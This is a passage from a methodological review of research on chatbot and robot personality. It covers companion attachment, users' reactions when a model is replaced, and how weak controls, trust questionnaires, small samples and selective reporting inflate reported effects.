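In *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships*, Bickmore and Picard (2005) asked 101 people to talk to a computerised exercise adviser every day for a month. One version had social skills such as empathy and small talk, while another gave exercise advice without them. After four weeks, people liked, respected and trusted the sociable adviser more and were keener to continue working with it.

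This result favours a designed personality more than most recent chatbot experiments do, particularly on trust. One likely reason is that the plain adviser was not designed to have social skills, whereas the plain version in a modern experiment is usually a friendly language model. A computer that made small talk was also much more unusual in 2005. The same questionnaire answer may need a different interpretation for different products, because wanting to continue can be a success for an exercise programme and a warning sign for a companion app.

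Long experiments with robots are rare, since each participant needs a machine at home. In one of the most relevant, *A Robotic Companion for Psychological Well-being* (2023), Jeong and colleagues followed 70 people who each used one of three robots for eight weeks. The first robot worked only as an assistant. The other two also led positive psychology exercises, one as an instructive coach and the other as a supportive companion. The companion built the strongest therapeutic alliance, the sense of working with a helper towards a shared goal, and its users' wellbeing improved the most.

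The comparison between coach and companion is the most useful because both led the same exercises. It suggests that a robot's manner can still matter after the first few weeks. But each group had only about 23 people, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The finding doesn't contradict the null result for wellbeing in the Kirk trial, because that chatbot offered no exercises for its manner to make more effective.

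### Attachment and addiction as disputed labels

"Attachment" and "addiction" have stricter meanings in psychology than in everyday speech. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review by Impram, Szabo and colleagues, published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. In classic attachment theory, a bond counts as attachment only if a person wants to stay close to the other, turns to them for comfort in distress, uses them as a secure base for exploring the world, and is distressed by separation. Addiction requires something different, such as losing control over a habit, letting it crowd out other parts of life, or continuing it despite real harm.

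Impram and colleagues conclude that people can form meaningful bonds with machines, but that the studies aren't good enough to establish either true attachment or a distinct addiction. This doesn't rule out either one. The records of the review's original search didn't survive, so the team reconstructed its set of studies and doesn't claim that it is complete. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* takes the opposing view that attachment theory fits AI companions.

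By these definitions, the Kirk trial measured separation distress directly and comfort-seeking partly, through participants' wish to discuss problems between sessions. It didn't test whether anyone used the chatbot as a secure base. It was also unlikely to detect addiction, because the researchers paid participants to use the chatbot on a fixed schedule and limited them to a few minutes each weekday, so they couldn't lose control of their use. The results are best described as closeness and mild longing, which might or might not develop into dependence.

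Questionnaires on "AI dependence" often blur these distinctions further. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that researchers adapted many of them from scales for social media, smartphone or internet addiction, and that some may confuse emotional with practical dependence. A programmer who is irritable when her chatbot is offline may be unable to finish her work. Another review, *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, found that even the studies of psychological dependence used very different frameworks, and one study applied a theory of romantic love to ChatGPT.

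The research behind these labels is also weak. In *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, Yan (2026) examined 22 empirical studies of conversational AI and rated the evidence as weaker in 16 and moderate in six. Yan selected and assessed the studies alone, so another reviewer might have rated some of them differently.

Serious cases do exist. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* describes an analysis of 334 Reddit posts and comments in which some users wrote that a chatbot dominated their thoughts or that they had tried to quit and failed. Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI’s new normal* includes an interview with a single mother who considers herself married to a ChatGPT-based companion. She was working with a therapist to reduce her time with it from 15 hours a day to eight. Fifteen hours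 a day almost certainly crowded out other parts of her life. But cases like hers can't show how common the problem is, or whether a less friendly chatbot would have prevented it.

### When a familiar personality disappears

Some of the most striking evidence of closeness comes from cases where companies changed or withdrew a personality that users knew. In February 2023, after an order from the Italian data protection authority, Replika removed erotic role-play for users worldwide. Companions that had flirted back now replied "let's change the subject". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes users who wrote of heartbreak and sexual rejection, and forum moderators who posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In March the company let existing users return to the earlier version.

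De Freitas and colleagues later compared this event with OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o by the reportedly colder GPT-5 in August 2025. According to *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), they classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Users of both wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become "someone else". Of the posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

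The timing makes it very likely that the changes caused the complaints. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) also cites an analysis that found an immediate rise in signs of anxiety, stress and grief in users' posts after 30 such disruptions, so the pattern doesn't depend on two unusual events. The number of users who felt this way is much less certain. People who post on these forums are probably keener than the average user, and upset users have more reason to post after a change than contented ones. The share of negative posts could therefore triple even if most users hardly noticed. The researchers also counted words in posts, which can't show whether anyone's mental health had clinically worsened.

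A survey in the earlier paper has the same problem. Its Replika users reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend. But all 101 had answered an advertisement on Replika forums, and De Freitas and colleagues say they don't regard their samples as representative.

Personality wasn't the only thing that changed in either case. Replika's subscribers lost a sexual feature they had paid for, and ChatGPT's users got a different model with different abilities and a different tone. People also protest changes to products that have no personality, and De Freitas and colleagues give New Coke as an example. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* reports on 1,482 posts from the campaign to bring back GPT-4o. About 27% showed emotional attachment to the model, for example by giving it a name or describing it as a friend.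 The study behind the article identified being forced to switch as the main reason for the collective protest.

Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, reviewed 14 studies of how people react when a companion changes or disappears. They rated 13 of these as high in quality, but the rating reflects only how well each study carried out its own design. Seven were qualitative and none was a randomised experiment. The review therefore supports the claim that some users describe their loss much as people describe a breakup or bereavement, but it cannot show how often a designed personality leads to such distress.

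Grief by itself doesn't show dependence either. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* likens the reactions to Replika's change to withdrawal, and suggests that chatbot use can produce patterns similar to behavioural addiction, even if they don't amount to a diagnosable condition. But people also grieve for friends who were good for them. To tell closeness from dependence, researchers would need to know how the companion had affected a user's life before the change, including whether it had displaced sleep, work or other people, and posts written after the loss rarely contain that information.

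## How comparison conditions and questionnaires can produce large effects

Many of the largest effects in this field come from experiments that compare a pleasant machine with an unpleasant one and ask people how much they trust each. *Designing Empathetic Companions* (Nardelli, Sgorbissa and Recchiuto, 2025) describes a typical example and, unusually, gives enough detail to work out where one of its large effects comes from.

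### Three conversations with Navel

Nardelli, who also led the robotic arm study, studied how a companion robot's personality affects trust and empathy. Her team at the University of Genoa had 28 people talk to Navel, a humanoid robot that makes eye contact and displays facial expressions. Each person had three open-ended conversations of five minutes, and Navel had a different personality in each.

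The researchers used the same three traits as for the arm (extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness) and set two of them to an extreme at a time. Navel might be agreeable and introverted, for example, or disagreeable and careless. This gave 12 personalities, each used in seven conversations. Navel was therefore agreeable in 28 conversations and disagreeable in 28. In the other 28, the researchers didn't vary its agreeableness.

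The agreeable Navel was friendly, polite and empathic. The disagreeable one was provocative, selfish and rude, and its program could favour actions that had made people angry before. In one example, a user asks what Navel has just said, and a disagreeable and careless Navel replies that cats have taken over the space base and that it doesn't really care.

After each conversation, participants rated how capable, reliable, sincere and ethical Navel seemed. The researchers treat these ratings as measures of four kinds of trust. Agreeableness affected all four ratings (p = 0.01 for capable and p < 0.001 for the others). Conscientiousness affected only how capable Navel seemed (p = 0.043), and extraversion had no detectable effect on any of the ratings.

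People's behaviour differed less than their ratings. Whatever Navel's personality, they mostly kept a neutral face, looked at the robot and spoke about the same number of words. But they spoke more happy sentences with the agreeable Navel and more angry, sad and disgusted ones with the disagreeable Navel. Nardelli and colleagues suggest the happier sentences may be a sign of trust, but these sentences may show only that people liked the agreeable Navel. Nobody had to follow Navel's advice or leave a task to it, so the study provides no evidence about reliance.

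### The missing neutral robot

Nardelli and colleagues conclude that agreeableness is important for "enhancing trust", but their statistical tests compared the agreeable Navel only with the rude one, not with an ordinary one. As with the warm and cold chatbots, this comparison can't show how much of the difference arose because friendliness increased trust and how much because rudeness reduced it.

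The paper doesn't give the average trust ratings, so readers can't check which happened. It does give the average ratings of how much people enjoyed the conversation, on a five-point scale:

| Navel's trait | Mean enjoyment | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 3.94 | 0.76 |
| Disagreeable | 2.98 | 0.99 |
| Extraverted | 3.84 | 0.69 |
| Introverted | 3.39 | 1.01 |
| Conscientious | 3.43 | 1.01 |
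| Careless | 3.58 | 0.97 |

From these one can calculate the average for the 28 conversations in which agreeableness didn't vary, a figure that Nardelli and colleagues don't report. Each conversation involved two traits, so it counts towards two of the six means. Since all six means cover the same number of conversations, their average is also the average of all 84 conversations:

(3.94 + 2.98 + 3.84 + 3.39 + 3.43 + 3.58) / 6 ≈ 3.527

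The 84 conversations also divide into three equal groups, with an agreeable Navel, a disagreeable Navel and a Navel whose agreeableness didn't vary. The means of these three groups must average 3.527 too, so

mean when agreeableness didn't vary = 3 × 3.527 − 3.94 − 2.98 ≈ 3.66

Friendliness therefore added about 0.28 points (3.94 − 3.66), while rudeness removed about 0.68 (3.66 − 2.98). Rudeness accounted for roughly 70% of the gap between the friendly and rude robots. The agreeable Navel has a large effect compared with the rude Navel (d ≈ 1.09), but the same ratings give a d of about 0.34 compared with the Navel whose agreeableness didn't vary.

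These estimates are imprecise. If we treat the conversations as independent, the 95% interval runs from about −0.15 to 0.71 for the gain from friendliness and from 0.19 to 1.17 for the loss from rudeness. The loss is 0.40 points larger than the gain, but the interval for that difference runs from about −0.4 to 1.2, so the two could be equal. Rudeness also changed ratings of Navel's apparent ability to feel emotions more than friendliness did, lowering them by 0.55 points where friendliness raised them by 0.21. This is weak confirmation that the loss is larger, because the same people gave both ratings after the same conversations.

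The robot that scored 3.66 wasn't truly neutral either, because in those 28 conversations Navel was at an extreme on both of the other traits, and its lines came from a language model, whose default manner is already friendly. Trust may not follow the same pattern as enjoyment, although the chatbot experiments on warmth suggest it often does.

Nardelli and colleagues could easily have added a neutral robot. Each trait in their system has a neutral setting of 0, so a fourth conversation per person with all three traits at 0 would have given 28 conversations with a neutral Navel. This would have added five minutes and one questionnaire per person. The Hamburg drawing robot also lacked a neutral version. An experimenter should still check that people perceive the "neutral" version as neutral. For a company, the most useful comparison is usually with the machine it already has, whether or not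 that machine is neutral.

### When extremes are the right choice

Nardelli and colleagues tested only the extremes of each trait because their system sets several traits at once, and each additional level would have multiplied the number of combinations. This is reasonable for an early experiment, when nobody knows whether a trait matters, because the widest contrast gives the best chance of finding out.

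Extreme contrasts are also suitable for testing a questionnaire rather than a design, because a trust questionnaire is of little use if its scores don't differ between trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. For this purpose, Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, had 1,485 people watch and rate interactions with both.

In the Genoa experiment, people clearly noticed whether Navel was extraverted or introverted (p < 0.001), but this had no detectable effect on any of the trust ratings. If such an extreme contrast makes little difference, a slightly livelier voice probably won't make much either. However, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect.

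Comparing robots with extremely different manners can show that manner can affect trust, but not how much trust a designer would gain by making an ordinary robot friendlier.

### One person counted as several

The 84 conversations came from only 28 people, but Nardelli and colleagues analysed the ratings with the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the ratings from two groups together and checks whether one group's ratings tend to be higher than chance would explain. Its p-values assume that the ratings are independent, meaning that knowing one wouldn't help you predict another. That assumption fails when one person gives several ratings, since a generous rater is likely to be generous each time.

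Counting repeated ratings from one person as if they came from different people can make a p-value too small. Suppose three people each rate a polite robot twice, three others each rate a rude robot twice, and every rating of the polite robot is higher than every rating of the rude one. The p-value is about 0.002 if the 12 ratings are analyzed as though they came from 12 people, but 0.10 if each of the six people contributes one rating.

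Using the Mann–Whitney test when the same people rate both robots can make the p-value too large. Suppose six people rate a rude robot 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on a ten-point scale, and each rates a polite robot one point higher. A test that compares each person's two ratings gives p ≈ 0.03. The Mann–Whitney test gives p ≈ 0.4 because it doesn't match the two ratings from each person, so the differences between people hide the effect.

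The Genoa analysis could have overstated or understated the significance of an effect, depending on which three personalities each participant met. The effects of agreeableness with p < 0.001 would probably remain significant in a better analysis. The effect of conscientiousness on perceived capability (p = 0.043) might not, and the effect of extraversion on enjoyment (p = 0.06) might become significant.

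Elmers, Inoue and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis and Detection of Differences in Spoken User Behaviors*, made the same mistake on a much larger scale. They compared how people talked to ERICA, a Japanese android, when it ran by itself and when a hidden person controlled it. The recordings came from 282 sessions, but the tests treated about 49,500 short stretches of speech as independent. In casual conversations, the average stretch was 10.6 characters long with the hidden operator and 9.9 without. The difference was small (d of about 0.08), but its p-value was below 0.001. A few talkative participants could produce such a difference. Elmers and colleagues also trained a program to guess from people's speech whether a hidden person was controlling the robot. For that analysis, they kept each person's speech together when splitting the data, so that the program couldn't succeed by recognising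 individual speakers.

A mixed model solves this problem by estimating each person's own tendency separately:

rating = average for that version of the robot + that person's usual generosity + chance

*Users and Wizards in Conversations* (Miniota, Torubarova and Pereira, 2026) used a model of this kind for 25 people who each talked to three versions of a robot. Such a model doesn't stop a rude robot from seeming worse straight after a polite one. An experimenter can check for this by analysing only each person's first conversation, but in the Genoa study that would leave about nine people with an agreeable Navel and nine with a disagreeable one.

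### Trust questions that measure liking

Navel's four trust scales come from the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust. Its 16 items are listed in *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024), from the HRI Scale Database, an online collection of questionnaires for human-robot interaction. On the ethical scale, respondents rate the robot as ethical, respectable, principled and having integrity. On the sincere scale, they rate it as sincere, genuine, candid and authentic.

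A rude robot is hardly respectable, so it scores lower on the ethical scale almost by definition. The disagreeable Navel also scored lower for sincerity, although a rude robot could still be candid, as rude people often are. This suggests that participants may have disliked it and rated it lower on everything.

The four significant results are therefore not four separate findings. Malle and Ullman, who developed the questionnaire, report in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (2023) that its scales often correlate above 0.5. In statistical analyses, the answers usually fall into only two groups, one about performance and one about morality. They also found some evidence that people can tell the scales apart. When people learned something specific about a robot, such as that it had been kind, their ratings of that quality changed more than their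 other ratings. But five minutes of small talk with a rude robot gives people little specific information about whether it is reliable.

Other questionnaires overlap more obviously with liking. The second version of Malle and Ullman's questionnaire includes a benevolence scale, with words such as "kind". The HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024) describes a questionnaire in which people estimate what percentage of the time a robot will be "friendly" and "pleasant". *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) mentions one with the item "I feel the robot is nice". If an experimenter makes a robot friendlier and people then rate it as friendlier, those ratings are a manipulation check, even if the questionnaire has "trust" in its title.

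Removing all these items would go too far, because good intentions are part of what people mean by trust. A patient who needs help getting out of bed depends on a carer's kindness as well as their strength. Researchers can instead report ratings of performance and morality separately. As Malle and Ullman suggest, they can also ask whether people would trust a robot with a particular act, such as Navel reminding them to take their tablets. Letting people choose between Navel's reminder and an ordinary alarm would be better still.

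Questionnaires about human-likeness have a similar problem. Ischen, Wang and Smit found that one aspect of how human a chatbot seems is how competent, warm and moral it seems. On a scale that includes this aspect, a warm chatbot counts as more human-like by definition. If the trust questionnaire also covers competence and morality, human-likeness and trust may correlate partly because the two questionnaires contain similar questions. The researchers recommend combining such scales with direct questions about how human the chatbot seems.

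In *We are all Individuals*, Lim, Lopes and colleagues (2023) showed 202 people two videos, each about 90 seconds long, of a robot barista taking a coffee order. The robot was outgoing in one video and reserved in the other. Of the viewers, 130 preferred the outgoing robot and 125 said they trusted it more. The two choices were strongly correlated (about 0.74). Many viewers may have picked a favourite and given the same answer to both questions, although they may instead have preferred a robot because they trusted it.

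These choices also make the difference in trust look larger than it was. About 62% of viewers trusted the outgoing robot more, but its average trust rating was only 4.98 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for the reserved one. That is a d of about 0.27, based on how much the difference varied from viewer to viewer. Lim and colleagues made the outgoing robot's voice louder than its standard voice and 20% higher and faster, and made the reserved robot's voice quieter and 20% lower and slower. No viewer saw a robot with the standard voice, so the reserved voice may have lowered trust without the outgoing one raising it.

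### Scales written for people or for automation

Some trust questionnaires use words, such as "principled", that fit people better than machines. Malle and Ullman let people answer "Does Not Fit" to any item, and they report that simpler robots get this answer more often, especially for moral qualities. Without that option, people who think an item doesn't apply still have to choose a number, and a low one looks like distrust. Nardelli and colleagues report using a five-point scale for Navel and don't mention a "Does Not Fit" option.

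Other questionnaires come from research on industrial and military automation. The one that Scharowski and Brühlmann tested dates from 2000 and is the most common trust questionnaire in AI research. Its developers treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, so researchers reverse the scores on the distrust questions and average all the answers. In Scharowski and Brühlmann's data, however, trust and distrust behaved as separate dimensions. For example, a person can have little trust in an unfamiliar chatbot without suspecting it of anything.

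A friendly manner may affect trust and distrust differently. Lim and colleagues used a short version of the same questionnaire, with three favourable statements and four unfavourable ones. On average, the outgoing robot barista scored 0.27 points better on the favourable statements but only 0.13 points better on the unfavourable ones. The two robots didn't differ detectably on "I distrust the robot's suggestions" (p = 0.205), the statement closest to reliance. Averaging all seven statements hides this difference. Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting trust and distrust separately and by testing a questionnaire on the kind of machine they want to study.

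### Guessing what the experimenter expects

Participants often try to work out what a study is about, and some then behave as they think they should. In 1962 the psychologist Martin Orne called the clues that reveal a hypothesis "demand characteristics", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Demand Characteristics in Imagery Experiments*. In the Genoa experiment, people met three very different Navels in a row, and after each conversation they rated that robot's personality, empathy and trustworthiness in one shuffled questionnaire. From these clues, they could easily have guessed that the researchers expected the rude robot to do badly.

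In *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments*, Iarygina, Hornbæk and Mottelson (2024) tested how much clues about a study's hypothesis affect its results. People who believed they were evaluating a keyboard based on research typed better and rated the keyboard more highly. In a second experiment, participants were asked to imagine a virtual-reality illusion in which people feel that a virtual body is their own. They gave the answers that the hypothesis predicted, even though they had not experienced the illusion. Similarly, when studies ask people to imagine a friendly robot, participants' answers may reflect how they expect people to react.

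*Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites substantial contrary evidence from Mummolo and Peterson. In their research, which had more than 12,000 participants, telling people the hypothesis did not change the results. That is a much larger test, but it used survey experiments, which people complete alone at a screen. Someone who has just spent 15 minutes in a laboratory with the researchers' own robot may feel more pressure to be helpful, so the size of the problem in robot experiments is uncertain.

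*Can Humans Detect AI?* also used two common precautions. It recruited people with a true but broad description of the study, and asked them afterwards what they thought it was about. However, if a rude robot makes the hypothesis more obvious, excluding people who guess it will remove more people from that robot's group, and the groups may no longer be comparable. It is safer to report the results with and without these people. In a study like the one in Genoa, it would also help to have each person meet only one personality and to ask about trust before asking about personality.

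### Videos instead of conversations

Participants in the barista study watched a video and had nothing at stake, like the people who watched videos of Jamie and Pepper. Video may exaggerate the effect of personality, because viewers have little besides the robot's manner to judge it by. It may also understate the effect, because a robot is less impressive on a screen than in person.

Results from video studies can also affect how later experiments are designed. Nardelli and colleagues used the barista study to estimate that they needed 26 people per group to detect an effect on trust. That is enough to detect an effect of about d = 1, but far too few to detect one as small as the barista study found.

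Videos are still useful for comparing several designs cheaply, if researchers then test the main result in person. *Vid2Real HRI* (2024) showed 385 people first-person videos of a robot that needed help getting through a door and behaved in one of four ways, then repeated the study with 26 people who met the robot in person. A live group of that size can reveal a serious conflict with the video results, but it can't confirm a small effect.

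### Hidden operators

In many robot experiments, a hidden person chooses what the robot says while participants believe that it acts by itself. Researchers call this the Wizard of Oz method. Miniota and colleagues showed how much the operator's equipment can affect what people think of a robot. Their 25 participants each had three five-minute conversations with a robotic head about ethical dilemmas, such as whether robots should be judges. The operators used different equipment for each conversation:

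| What the operator had | Average delay before the robot replied | Likeability (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video, an automatic transcript and buttons for prepared lines | 6.7 s | 2.88 |
| The same, plus live sound | 2.7 s | 3.55 |
| A virtual-reality headset and free speech in their own voice | 2.3 s | 4.04 |

Letting the operator hear the participant raised the robot's likeability by about two-thirds of a point and made it seem more intelligent, even though the prepared lines and the kind of voice stayed the same. The further rise with the headset is harder to interpret because that version combined a human voice, natural facial expressions and free conversation. When asked afterwards, 42% of participants said they suspected that a person was controlling it.

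A hidden operator could easily distort an experiment on robot personality. If the operator takes longer to find the right lines for a reserved robot, people may like it less because of the delay. Operators usually know which personality they are playing, so they may also put more effort into the likeable one. Riek (2012) reviewed 54 hidden-operator experiments with robots from 2001 to 2011 and found that only two reported measuring the operator's mistakes.

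People may also behave differently when a person controls the robot. In the casual conversations with ERICA, participants laughed in 4.0% of stretches of speech with the hidden operator and in 2.4% without. The statistical problem described above makes this difference less certain than its p-value suggests. The operators also spoke in their own voices, which may have contributed to the difference.

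Experimenters who need an operator should record delays and mistakes for each personality and include differences between operators in the analysis, as Miniota and colleagues did. Language models have made operators less necessary. In the Genoa study, Navel held open conversations by itself, so the study avoids operator delays, mistakes and differences.

### First meetings

Participants were meeting each of Navel's personalities for the first time, and most other robot studies also cover only a first meeting. *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* cites a review in which only five of 96 human-robot interaction studies had each user interact with a robot more than once.

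Novelty distorts a comparison when it helps one version more than the other. If people are equally excited about two new robots, both sets of ratings rise and the difference between them stays the same. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, the friendlier chatbots lost much of their early lead, possibly because novelty had helped them more at first.

*Virtual Agent Tutors in Sheltered Workshops* (2025) cites a study in which people's interest in a task had dropped after their second interaction with a chatbot, compared with a human partner. In *Participant Perceptions of a Robotic Coach Conducting Positive Psychology Exercises* (2022), people said the robot surprised them at first, but then they got used to it. One participant felt better prepared in later sessions but reflected less, because the robot had become predictable.

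The best way to deal with people's initial surprise at a robot is to have them return to the same personality several times, as in *Feeding the Coffee Habit* (2023), a long-term study of a robot barista. If an experimenter can add only one session, a practice conversation with a neutral robot would reduce the surprise. It wouldn't show whether people tire of a particular personality, because they would still meet that personality only once.

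## How small samples and selective reporting inflate effects

A robot experiment can have a neutral comparison, a sound questionnaire and several sessions per person, and still exaggerate the effect of personality because too few people took part. Suppose a friendly manner truly raises rated trust by d = 0.3, and an experimenter compares 30 people who meet a friendly robot with 30 who meet a neutral one. Chance alone typically throws the result off by about

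√(2/30) ≈ 0.26

A difference is significant at the usual 0.05 level only if it is about twice that size, or d = 0.52. The true effect is well below this, so the experiment gives a significant result only when chance exaggerates the friendly robot's advantage enough. That happens about one time in five, and the significant results average about d = 0.66, more than twice the true effect.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it can happen even when everyone is honest and careful. If every team reported its result, the overestimates and underestimates would cancel out and the average would be 0.3. The exaggeration appears when people publish, read or remember only the significant results.

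An experiment's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. For a true effect of d = 0.3, power and exaggeration change with the size of the groups:

| People per group | Smallest significant d | Power | Average exaggeration in significant results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.75 | 12% | about 3 times |
| 30 | 0.52 | 21% | 2.2 times |
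| 100 | 0.28 | 56% | 1.3 times |
| 175 | 0.21 | 80% | 1.1 times |

The 1994 experiment on politeness to computers had ten people per group, so only an effect size (d) above about 0.94 would have been significant. Any significant result would therefore have looked large, even if the true effect was small.

*Crisis Ahead?* (Leichtmann et al., 2022) examined nine meta-analyses to judge how reliable research on human-robot interaction is likely to be. In three of them, the median total sample sizes were 22, 29 and 37 participants. Split into two groups, that is 11 to 19 people per group, close to the top row of the table. The meta-analyses mostly found small to moderate effects, so many of these studies probably had little chance of detecting the effects they were looking for.

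An experiment in which each person meets both robots needs far fewer people, because differences between strict and generous raters no longer matter. If a person's two ratings correlate at 0.5, about 90 people are enough to detect d = 0.3 with 80% power, compared with 350 split between two groups. But 90 is still more than twice the largest of those medians.

Few teams report how they chose their sample size. Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues (*Have I Got the Power?*, 2022) checked 68 papers with experiments from two robotics conferences in 2019 and 2020. Five reported a power calculation, and only three of those teams had made it before collecting data. This suggests that many teams recruited as many people as they conveniently could, though an unreported calculation doesn't prove that a sample was too small.

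Low power also makes a significant result less likely to be real. In an invented example, researchers test 100 ideas about robot personality, of which 30 are true with an effect of 0.3 and 70 are false. With 30 people per group, they detect about 6 of the true ideas, and about 3.5 of the false ones reach significance by chance, so more than a third of the significant findings are wrong. With 175 people per group, they detect 24 of the true ideas, and the share of wrong findings falls to about 13%.

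### How an exaggerated effect spreads

Researchers who plan their sample sizes often take the expected effect from an earlier study. Suppose a team reads that a friendly manner raises trust by d = 0.66 and wants 80% power. The usual calculation gives about 37 people per group. If the true effect is 0.3, the experiment has only about 25% power, and the team would have needed 175 people per group to reach 80%.

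If the team gets a significant result anyway, its estimate will average about 0.60, which seems to confirm the original 0.66. If the result isn't significant, the team may suspect its robot or voice settings and not publish it. Either way, the next team will also read that the effect is large.

The Hamburg drawing robot is a real example of a sample planned from a large published effect. Becker and colleagues calculated that they needed 29 people per group for 95% power, assuming an effect of r = 0.44. In standard deviations this is

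d = 2 × 0.44 / √(1 − 0.44²) ≈ 0.98

To detect an effect of 0.3 with the same power, they would have needed about 290 people per group.

The study cites the meta-analysis of personality and robot acceptance by Esterwood and colleagues for its expected effect size. But that meta-analysis is about the users' personality, not the robot's, so even an accurate result from it couldn't be used to work out how many participants the study needed.

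The sample of 63 people was large enough to detect a difference in likeability, which was even larger than expected because the rude robot was so unpopular. But the study also used this sample to test whether agreeableness improves motivation and task performance, which a rude remark probably affects less. The sample may have been much too small to detect effects on these more important outcomes.

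It is safer to base the sample size on the smallest worthwhile effect. If a hospital would pay for a friendlier robot voice only if it raised trust by at least d = 0.2, the experiment needs nearly 400 people per group, whatever earlier papers reported. If that is too expensive, the team at least knows in advance that a non-significant result won't rule out a worthwhile effect.

### Testing many outcomes and traits

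When there is no real effect, a single test at the 0.05 level gives a false alarm 5% of the time. Leichtmann and colleagues calculate what happens with five independent tests:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

Personality experiments make it easy to run many statistical tests. Testing five traits against four trust scales takes 20 tests, and if each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is about 64%. People's answers to similar questions tend to be correlated, which lowers the figure somewhat, but it remains far above 5%.

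The simplest correction for running many tests is to divide the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. Becker and colleagues calculated 20 correlations between questionnaire answers and either the game score or the time people spent with the robot, and they don't mention correcting for this. Five correlations had p-values below 0.05. Chance alone would produce about one, so some of the five are probably real. But none of them meets the corrected threshold of 0.0025, since the smallest p-value was 0.004. The abstract's suggestion about task performance is based on two correlations, with p-values of 0.009 and 0.037.

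The size of a reported effect also depends heavily on which outcome a team chooses to emphasise. *What Does a Meow Mean?* (2026) tested a companion robot that communicates without words. Its 315 participants met the robot with all its signals, without its sounds, or without its display. Removing the display made the robot much harder to understand (d = 1.18) but only slightly less acceptable (d = 0.31), and the difference in acceptance became significant only after the second round (p = 0.028). The paper reports all of this, but a team that reported only the larger figure could have claimed that the display had a huge effect on "user experience".

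A team that reports only the best of several outcomes can find an effect where none exists. Suppose a robot's personality has no effect, and a team with 30 people per group measures four unrelated outcomes, such as enjoyment, perceived safety, time spent and intention to use. On average, the most favourable of the four will show a d of about 0.27. If the team calls that outcome "acceptance", and other teams do the same with their own best outcomes, a meta-analysis of their papers will show that personality raises acceptance by about 0.27. Meta-analyses in this field are open to this problem because they combine preferences, safety ratings and time spent under one name. Even if nobody selects outcomes deliberately, a broad label lets different results count as confirmation of the same claim.

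A team can also choose its hypothesis after seeing the data. Leichtmann and colleagues give the example of a researcher who finds no overall effect, then tries many combinations of variables until he finds an effect that holds only for men over 52 living in Upper Austria. Few papers go that far, but a robot team might reasonably run separate tests on men and women, younger and older people, outgoing and reserved people, and lonely and less lonely people. Those eight comparisons give up to about a one-in-three chance of a false alarm. Running them is fine if the paper presents the result as an idea for another experiment. But if the introduction says that the team expected lonely people to prefer the friendly robot, readers can't tell that this was one of eight comparisons.

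### Unpublished results and funnel plots

Journals and conferences tend to prefer positive results, and researchers who expect a rejection may not bother to write up a null one. The effect on a meta-analysis can be large. If ten teams each test a true effect of 0.3 with 30 people per group, about two will get significant results, which average 0.66. The other eight average about 0.21. A meta-analysis of only the two significant studies would report 0.66. If half of the other eight were also published, it would report

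(2 × 0.66 + 4 × 0.21) / 6 ≈ 0.36

So it isn't necessary to recover every missing study, but a literature that contains almost no null results will mislead.

Meta-analysts look for missing studies with a funnel plot, which charts each study's effect against its precision. Large studies should cluster near the true effect and small ones should scatter widely on both sides, forming an upside-down funnel. If small studies with weak results have gone unpublished, one lower corner of the funnel is empty, and the remaining small studies show larger effects than the large ones.

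The evidence from funnel plots is mixed. Leichtmann and colleagues note that a funnel plot in the meta-analysis of users' personality suggested a biased literature. But Roesler and colleagues' much larger meta-analysis of human-like robots found asymmetry in the opposite direction from what one would expect if small studies with disappointing results were mostly missing. This is evidence against the simplest version of the criticism, that human-like robots seem to do so well because failed experiments went unpublished.

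A symmetrical funnel plot doesn't rule out bias, however. The plot compares small studies with larger ones, so it works poorly if nearly all the studies are small and overestimate the effect by similar amounts. It also can't detect a bias that affects studies of every size, such as reporting the best of four outcomes or comparing a pleasant robot with an unpleasant one. And a plot can be asymmetrical even when no study is missing. Large studies often use online videos and small ones live robots, so the plot will be lopsided if videos produce bigger effects. Results in this field vary so much that it is hard to tell whether asymmetry comes from missing studies or from differences in method.

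Selective reporting can inflate the average effect by leaving out some small studies, while less reliable robots in the remaining small studies can reduce it. Because these distortions can partly cancel out, a funnel plot that is symmetrical, or that leans the opposite way from what selective reporting would produce, is weaker evidence of an unbiased literature than it seems.

### What happened when researchers repeated robot experiments

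Repeating an experiment with more people is the direct way to find out whether an effect is exaggerated. A large project that repeated published psychology studies reproduced 39 of 100 effects. Robot researchers have repeated far fewer studies, partly because robots are expensive and many laboratories build their own.

Leichtmann and colleagues describe how Ullman and colleagues (2021) came to doubt one of their own experiments on human-robot trust, which had only 42 participants. Ullman's team repeated it with 140 people and a different robot, with 200 people and the same robot, and with 396 people online. None of the three replications reproduced most of the original results, and the team concluded that their main finding had been a false positive.

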